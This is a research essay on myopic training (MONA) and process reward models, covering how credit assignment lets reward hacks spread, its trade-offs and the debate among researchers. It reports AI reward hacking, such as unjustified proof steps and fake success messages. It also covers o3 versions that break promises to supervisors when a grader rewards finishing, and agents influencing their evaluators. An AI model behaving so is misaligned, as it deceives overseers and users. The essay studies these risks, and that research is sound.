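Suppose a PRM tends to overlook unjustified symmetry claims near the end of solutions, scoring them 1.0 and careful work 0.5. Myopic training will reinforce the claims there. The habit may then spread to the start of solutions, even if the PRM scores such a claim at 0.7 there and a justified lemma at 0.8. The score difference that directly discourages the claim in step 1 is only 0.1, while the difference that encourages it later is 0.5. The habit may spread this way even though no reward passes between steps.

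This route is more limited than ordinary credit assignment because it can spread only habits that score well somewhere by themselves. It does not reinforce a set-up step whose only benefit is a later reward. In the MONA paper's coding and loan tasks, the same network wrote both steps and the myopic agents still avoided the hack. That is encouraging, but the two steps in each task were quite different. A habit that helps with writing a program may have little effect on writing tests. Two lines of a proof have much more in common, so habits may spread between them more easily.

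*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a habit can spread although no reward mentions it. In its simplest experiment, the reward depends only on an action's quality, but some actions also have a trait that tends to accompany quality. Training makes the trait more common. If the trait tends to accompany *low* quality, training makes it rarer. This matches the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

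change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Myopic training changes which rewards reinforce an action, but a trait that accompanies high scores for individual steps can still become more common.

Developers can also bring outcomes back in when they choose between training runs. Suppose two myopic runs differ by chance, so that one model starts with the rigged simplification 5% of the time and the other 30% of the time. If the simplification always passes the answer check and honest work passes half the time, the pass rates are

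first model: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

second model: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

A developer who keeps the model with the higher pass rate keeps the one that hacks more. Using pass rate to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a learning rate or a prompt for the grader can also select for hacking.

Choosing once between a few models applies little selection pressure, but repeating the choice, with each winner as the starting point for the next round, amounts to a slow form of outcome-based training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found a related effect. Adding an outer learning loop, which adjusts the learner itself, can lead a system to improve its performance by changing its own future inputs, even when the inner training seems to give it no reason to.

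Farquhar and colleagues say that they chose settings under which both ordinary training and MONA worked, without tuning them to a particular quantity. This avoids most of this pressure in their experiments. A company that compares hundreds of runs on benchmark scores would apply much more.

### Learned goals that reach beyond the step

Training on short-term rewards does not guarantee that a model will have short-term goals. Richard Ngo raised this problem in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020). Farquhar and colleagues cite it when they warn that a model may learn to optimize for something in its own reasoning. They add that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged.

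A model might learn the goal of satisfying whatever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

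| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied.

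This suggests what could go wrong if a reward-seeking model wrote the solutions in the running example, though it was not a test of myopic training and does not show that the models planned across steps. A model trying to maximize its *total* score would choose the rigged simplification. Myopic training would push against this, because the simplification scores 0.7 and the lemma 0.8. If the two scored the same, training could not distinguish a model that maximized only the current score from one that maximized the total, and the second kind could set up the hack every time. A developer might also begin myopic training with a model that had already learned to seek reward during outcome-based training.

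It is unclear how general the o3 result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would do very well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

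Researchers are now trying to predict when models would learn to seek reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is rare at the start, because trying to please the grader works in many more environments than most other habits do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Neither paper is specifically about step rewards, but the argument in *Physics of RL* could apply to a PRM that grades every step of many kinds of problem. Pleasing the PRM would earn reward within each step, so myopic training wouldn't remove the advantage.

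In their post, Farquhar and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an agent might reason about its learned goals and how it was built, then choose a single step that commits its future selves to those goals. Reinforcement learning would give it no incentive to do so, but an agent that performs well in other ways might also tend to think this is a good idea. They don't think this will necessarily happen, and they argue that developers have finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than anyone has over people.

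A commenter on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* agrees that a set-up which should produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones, and gives this as a reason to want MONA even though outcome-based training is already fairly limited in time. This is a reasonable argument for preferring MONA to ordinary training, which can directly reward a model for acting on longer-term goals, but it doesn't show that a model trained with MONA will lack such goals. Højmark and colleagues' method could help test this by comparing models that received the same feedback with and without credit from later steps.

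## Training set-ups that keep the guarantee, and what they cost

A developer can meet both the horizon and source conditions with ordinary training tools. The table lists seven set-ups with a verdict on each. "Judged" labels come from a person or model that scores a step without seeing what follows it.

| Set-up | Horizon condition | Source condition | Myopic guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged labels, each step credited with its own score | Holds | Holds | Kept |
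| Judged labels, scores summed | Fails | Holds | Lost |
| Roll-out labels, each step credited with its own score | Holds | Fails | Lost |
| Judged labels, own score only, plus an outcome reward for the last step | Holds | Holds | Kept |
| Judged labels with an M-step horizon | Fails inside the window | Holds | Lost inside the window, weaker beyond it |
| Step-level preference training | Holds | Depends on how the labeller chooses | Kept if the labeller sees no continuation |
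| A PRM that only ranks finished solutions | No training | No training | Not at stake |

Rewarding each step only for its own judged score applies MONA to a chain of thought. Summing the scores also gives an early step credit for later steps, which is how the rigged simplification earns more reward than the honest lemma in the running example. Roll-out labels favour the simplification even without summing, because they already depend on how the finished solution turns out.

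When the outcome reward applies only to the last step, earlier steps get no credit for the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues used this set-up in their coding and loan tasks, so it has the most direct experimental support of any in the table.

In step-level preference training, a labeller compares two candidate next steps written from the same point, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The comparison includes no later reward. A labeller who reads only the two steps would prefer the honest lemma, while a program that prefers whichever step leads to more passing answers would choose the simplification.

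Ranking finished solutions doesn't change the solver's weights, so it gives the solver no incentive to hack, but it can still select hacks. Suppose the solver writes the rigged simplification in 10% of its attempts. There is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts contains it, and a PRM that multiplies step scores would typically rank that attempt above an honest one, with a score of 0.70 against 0.40. If the developer then trains the solver on the top-ranked solutions, early steps get credit for the score of the whole solution and the horizon condition fails.

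### Limiting the horizon to M steps

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. It credits a step with the rewards inside a window of M steps, plus the overseer's approval at the end of the window:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(M−1)r_M + approval at the end of the window

Here r₁ is the step's own instantaneous reward. With M at 1, this is MONA.

A window cuts off later rewards more sharply than discounting does. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps later would add about 1.07 to the credit for the step that set it up, while with a five-step window it would add nothing directly.

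The incentive for multi-step hacks returns inside the window. If the scores in the running example count as instantaneous rewards, a two-step window is enough to favour the simplification. The approval at the end of the window also rewards the model for influencing what the overseer will think several steps later.

As in the grid world, a developer who doesn't know the hack can't tell whether M is short enough. Counting steps is especially unreliable for written reasoning, because a model can often make the same argument in fewer lines.

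When the DeepMind team removed approval from the grid world, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, as they did with noisy approval. But they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval. A developer with a poor judge might therefore gain little safety by adding that judge's approval.

### Building a trainer with per-step credit

Suppose a model writes a 20-line solution. To split it into one-step episodes, as Farquhar and colleagues did, the trainer makes 20 records, each with a prompt (the problem and the lines so far), a response (the next line) and a reward (that line's judged score). Training changes the probability of the response and treats the prompt as fixed text.

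Byrnes describes the same requirement more generally. Each update should treat everything the AI did before the current step as given, and the training signal should stop at the step boundary. If a network carries an internal state from one step to the next, the developer also has to cut the gradient between those steps.

The trainer can include an outcome reward by adding it to the last record. The last step then needs a length limit, because otherwise the model could leave all the real work until the end, and the outcome reward would cover a whole exploit in a single step.

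Because the records are independent, the developer doesn't have to label every step. In the scheme Byrnes describes, an auditor evaluates a small fraction of the proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and training uses only those evaluations.

The trainer also has to set the step boundaries, so that the model can't merge steps. For written reasoning, the program that runs the model can stop it after a set number of tokens and score whatever it has written.

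A baseline can also let a later score affect the credit for an earlier step. This happens when the trainer subtracts the average of all the step scores in a group, as DeepSeek's step-level GRPO does. In a group of eight two-step solutions, lowering one solution's second score by 0.5 lowers the average by about 0.03, which slightly raises the credit for that solution's first step.

Comparing each step only with other candidates from the same point avoids the problem. This need not mean generating more text, since eight candidates for each line of a 20-line solution come to 160 lines, the same as eight complete solutions. However, the candidates are less varied because they all branch off a single solution.

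A critic's forecast for the state before the step is also a safe baseline, but the guarantee holds only if the step's credit excludes the critic's forecast for the state after it.

The judge should stay frozen during a training run, or be trained separately, on new judgements of individual steps. Its training data should not include which solutions passed. It also needs its own weights, because if one network both acts and judges, every update to the agent changes the judge.

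A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post sketched a way to collect such judgements. A human rater sees the problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps, while AI debaters argue over which step is better. A judge model learns to imitate the rater, and its scores train the model that supplies approval.

This scheme needs no outcome data, but one of the commenter's sample arguments is that an incorrect step can still bring the agent closer to the final answer. A rater who accepted this might approve the false symmetry claim in the running example, so the rating instructions should tell raters to reject that argument.

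The agent could also explain each step to the judge. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the argument for MONA still holds in this case, but single-step hacking can become more likely, presumably because the agent can learn to write persuasive explanations.

### When the judge sees the immediate result

Rohin Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the next screen, and this fits the formal proof. In the MONA paper's causal diagram, approval already depends on the situation that a step immediately produces, so the agent has a reason to influence that situation but not anything after it.

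The exception is safe only if the immediate result is small. If one tool call runs a script that finishes the whole task and prints the final score, the "next screen" contains the outcome. A developer can hide such reports from the judge or split the script into several steps. The agent could also learn to run commands that print a false success message, but this would be a single-step hack.

### When the reward is an immediate gain in answer quality

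Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, trained a question-answering system, M-ASK, with rewards that look even more like MONA's. One Qwen2.5-7B network plays several roles, such as searching, summarizing documents and updating notes. After each turn of searching, an answering role writes a provisional answer, and the trainer measures its word overlap with the true answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for the turn is

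overlap after the turn − overlap before the turn

M-ASK fails the horizon condition because training credits each turn with its discounted return, so an early turn also gets credit for later improvements to the answer.

Crediting each turn only with its own gain wouldn't be enough to restore the guarantee. The reward would still depend on what the answering role writes after the search turn, so a summary that steered that role towards a high-scoring answer would get a higher reward. The loan task had the same structure, with a slanted summary followed by a decision.

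This failure is probably mild in M-ASK because the true answer is fixed, and the obvious way for a provisional answer to overlap more with it is to be closer to correct. The failure would matter more if another model graded the provisional answers on how convincing they were.

Cutting off later gains would also leave some necessary searches unrewarded, as with reading the list of alarms in Ma and colleagues' example. To find out who runs the company that developed ChatGPT, for instance, the system first has to identify the company, and that search may leave the overlap at 0.

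Chen and colleagues found that replacing the rewards for each turn with one final score lowered average performance on multi-step questions by about 15 points. This is good evidence for rewarding each turn, but both versions passed credit back to earlier turns.

### Published methods that train each step separately

Besides SWiRL, at least two published methods make each step its own training episode. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Deng, Hsu and colleagues take solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, and divide them into numbered steps. A smaller model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, thinks privately, and then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between its step and the expert's:

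2 × matching length / total length of both steps

If the model's step has 40 characters, the expert's has 60, and 30 characters match, the reward is 0.6. Training compares the step only with other attempts from the same starting point, so the horizon condition holds.

The source condition mostly holds too, since nothing that happens after the model's step affects its reward. But the method uses expert solutions that reached the correct answer, so some outcome information still affects the reward. If the expert passed the answer check with the rigged simplification, the model would learn to copy that simplification. The model still has no incentive to discover a new multi-step hack.

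This method beat training on final answers alone, but Deng and colleagues got their best results by adding ordinary outcome-based training afterwards. That stage rewards each response as a whole, so the guarantee no longer covers the links between the response's steps.

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same reward for models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Its model first imitates worked examples, then trains on separate steps, each starting from the reference solution up to that point. The table compares it with two other tool-using models of the same size, both trained with outcome rewards.

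| Model based on Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTool, imitation only | 38.3 | 25.8 | 70.4 | 20.4 |
| DeepTool, imitation and per-step training | 40.4 | 28.6 | 84.7 | 28.6 |
| ZeroTIR | 39.6 | 25.0 | 80.2 | 22.5 |
| ARPO | 30.0 | 30.0 | 78.8 | not given |

Models trained with per-step credit can do well in mathematics. The comparison doesn't show how much per-step credit reduces performance, though, because imitation accounts for most of DeepTool's gain on some tests. The untrained model scored 3.2 on AIME 2024. Per-step training lowered a few scores, such as AMC 2023, which fell from 68.1 to 64.0.

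Both methods leave the model little room to improve on its teacher, because a better step gets less reward if it looks different from the teacher's. They also start each step from the teacher's work, so the model gets less practice at recovering from its own mistakes. He et al. partly make up for this by planting errors in the example solutions. MONA has neither limitation, because it splits the model's own trajectories into steps and a judge can approve an unfamiliar step.

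Neither method scores the private thinking before each step, so training puts no direct pressure on that text to look good. This is a safety benefit because people may want to monitor the thinking. But the guarantee then applies only between visible steps, and the thinking before a step can contain any amount of planning.

### Why the cost could be large

Myopic training discards the information that later rewards give about which steps work. Suppose an obscure lemma raises the chance of solving a problem from 50% to 90%. The judge fails to recognise its purpose and scores it 0.5, but scores a familiar lemma 0.6, so myopic training favours the familiar one. A model trained on later rewards could learn to use the obscure lemma, in the same way that it learns the rigged simplification.

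Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss. They think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like move 37 from the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. They also say MONA will earn less *measured* reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. Whether it does worse at the real task depends on how well the reward measures performance on that task.

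Byrnes expects a far greater loss once AI is capable enough for alignment to really matter. He calls the loss "potentially infinite", meaning that such a system might be unable to do anything significant. He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email. The employee cares about the email's effects only as far as the boss can foresee them. Even a lazy or dishonest person doesn't think like this, because they know they will have to deal with the reply.

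In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Because training favours whatever scores highest, the auditor must be able to pick the useful proposal out of perhaps a million similar ones, not just confirm that a good one is good. Byrnes thinks the auditor could have to redo much of the project to do this.

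He sees a related problem with gathering information. Suppose the AI asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't check whether the AI is unsure, so training rewards requests that seem informative to the auditor, whether or not they fill a gap in what the AI knows.

These are serious objections for long projects in which much of the relevant knowledge is never written down. They are weaker for a language model agent if most of what it has learned is in a log that the judge can read. Byrnes says that his argument assumes a different kind of AI, one that learns more like he thinks the human brain does, and might not apply to language models. He also thinks that current systems might lose nothing from such a set-up, and might even benefit.

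### Shah's replies and the evidence so far

Shah's public replies about the drawbacks were mostly to other critics. He told the commenter who worried about fooled judges to expect an agent that was inefficient rather than useless, but he took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

The same commenter imagined a training run with a trillion actions of about ten tokens each, and 10,000 tokens of debate about every action. The debates would then use a thousand times as many tokens as the actions. Shah thought an agent that weak wouldn't need debate. Even with debate, judging 100 actions at a time, as he suggested, would reduce the ratio from 1,000 to 10.

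Another commenter asked whether the agent would only learn to do what its overseer would have chosen, in which case a developer could skip the training and let the overseer act. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that true performance rose during MONA training in both the coding and loan tasks, so the agents learned something new. But part of the feedback came from running the code and checking the loan decisions, so the gain wasn't due only to an AI overseer's opinions.

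This evidence comes from tasks with two steps and a deliberately flawed reward. On a longer task, the agent that Heath briefly trained with a learned overseer usually failed. A reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being hackable. Farquhar and colleagues agreed these would be valuable but said the core team had moved on to other work.

### Whether developers should use it now

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to improve monitoring first, and see MONA as preparation for systems whose reward hacks people can no longer detect. When someone asked why companies hadn't already adopted it, Shah declined to speculate about their reasons but doubted that any lab was efficient enough to have tried every good idea. He also said there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers probably wouldn't want to accept MONA's drawbacks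 yet.

In a discussion of research priorities in early 2025, Shah said that companies could use MONA in production almost immediately, because training with it had been about as easy as ordinary reinforcement learning. He saw the main unsolved problem as how to provide approval that makes the model perform well, and he expected a company's first attempt to go badly if nobody had practised beforehand.

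Another safety researcher in that discussion doubted that the AI systems that companies will use to speed up safety research will have long-term reward hacks that nobody can see. For those systems, he would rather put effort into other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. He also thought that companies would switch to shorter horizons by themselves if long ones caused obvious trouble. He said he would change his mind if MONA reduced performance by only a tiny amount, or if there were decent evidence of invisible hacks with catastrophic consequences that MONA would prevent.

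Shah replied that a company might see the damage without recognizing the cause. For example, a coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. When bugs appear months later, the company might blame them on the difficulty of anticipating everything. If it then tried MONA, it might notice that the new agent's code caused fewer bugs, even though nobody had diagnosed the original problem. The other researcher found this plausible, especially once long-term failures start to appear in products.

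Shah makes a good case for research in his reply, but he doesn't show that current developers should accept the drawbacks. His example is hypothetical, and a company could also find the missing checks by reviewing the code.

### Why outcome-based training won

In a separate exchange in 2025, participants discussed why safety researchers had stopped promoting process-based training. One answered that training on outcomes worked better and hadn't yet produced the unreadable reasoning that many people had feared. It was causing plenty of reward hacking, he said, but the hacking was usually visible in the chain of thought. He concluded that developers will cross a safety line if doing so is very useful and poses no serious immediate danger.

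Shah disputed the history, saying that safety researchers had never agreed on such a line. He said many people at OpenAI had preferred outcome rewards for *safety* reasons, because scoring the chain of thought could teach models to make it look good. He estimated that perhaps five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind had favoured process-based training on safety grounds.

He considered the question open. He had no objection to outcome rewards for short tasks with checkable answers, but he cared much more about long tasks with vague goals. So the success of outcome-based training in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about the tasks he wants MONA for.

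### Which tasks suit the trade

Myopic training seems least worthwhile when a reliable program can check the result, as with a formal proof, because a step judge then adds its own mistakes and prevents few harmful hacks. It also does badly when a useful step makes sense only in hindsight, or when judging a step is as hard as finding it.

This set-up looks better for long tasks in which the agent can influence how people or programs evaluate its work, provided a judge can understand each step. Examples include an agent that writes the tests for its own code, and an assistant that deals with the same customers for months and whose developer measures their satisfaction.

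Farquhar and colleagues would also consider MONA for some systems before AI becomes much more capable. They have in mind a developer who can't accept even rare disguised failures of some safety property and doesn't trust a monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

Open-ended research and engineering are the hardest cases in which to decide whether MONA is suitable. Success can take years to measure and an agent may be able to fake it, which favours MONA. But these projects also depend on hunches and accumulated context that a judge may not share, so Byrnes's objection is strongest here.
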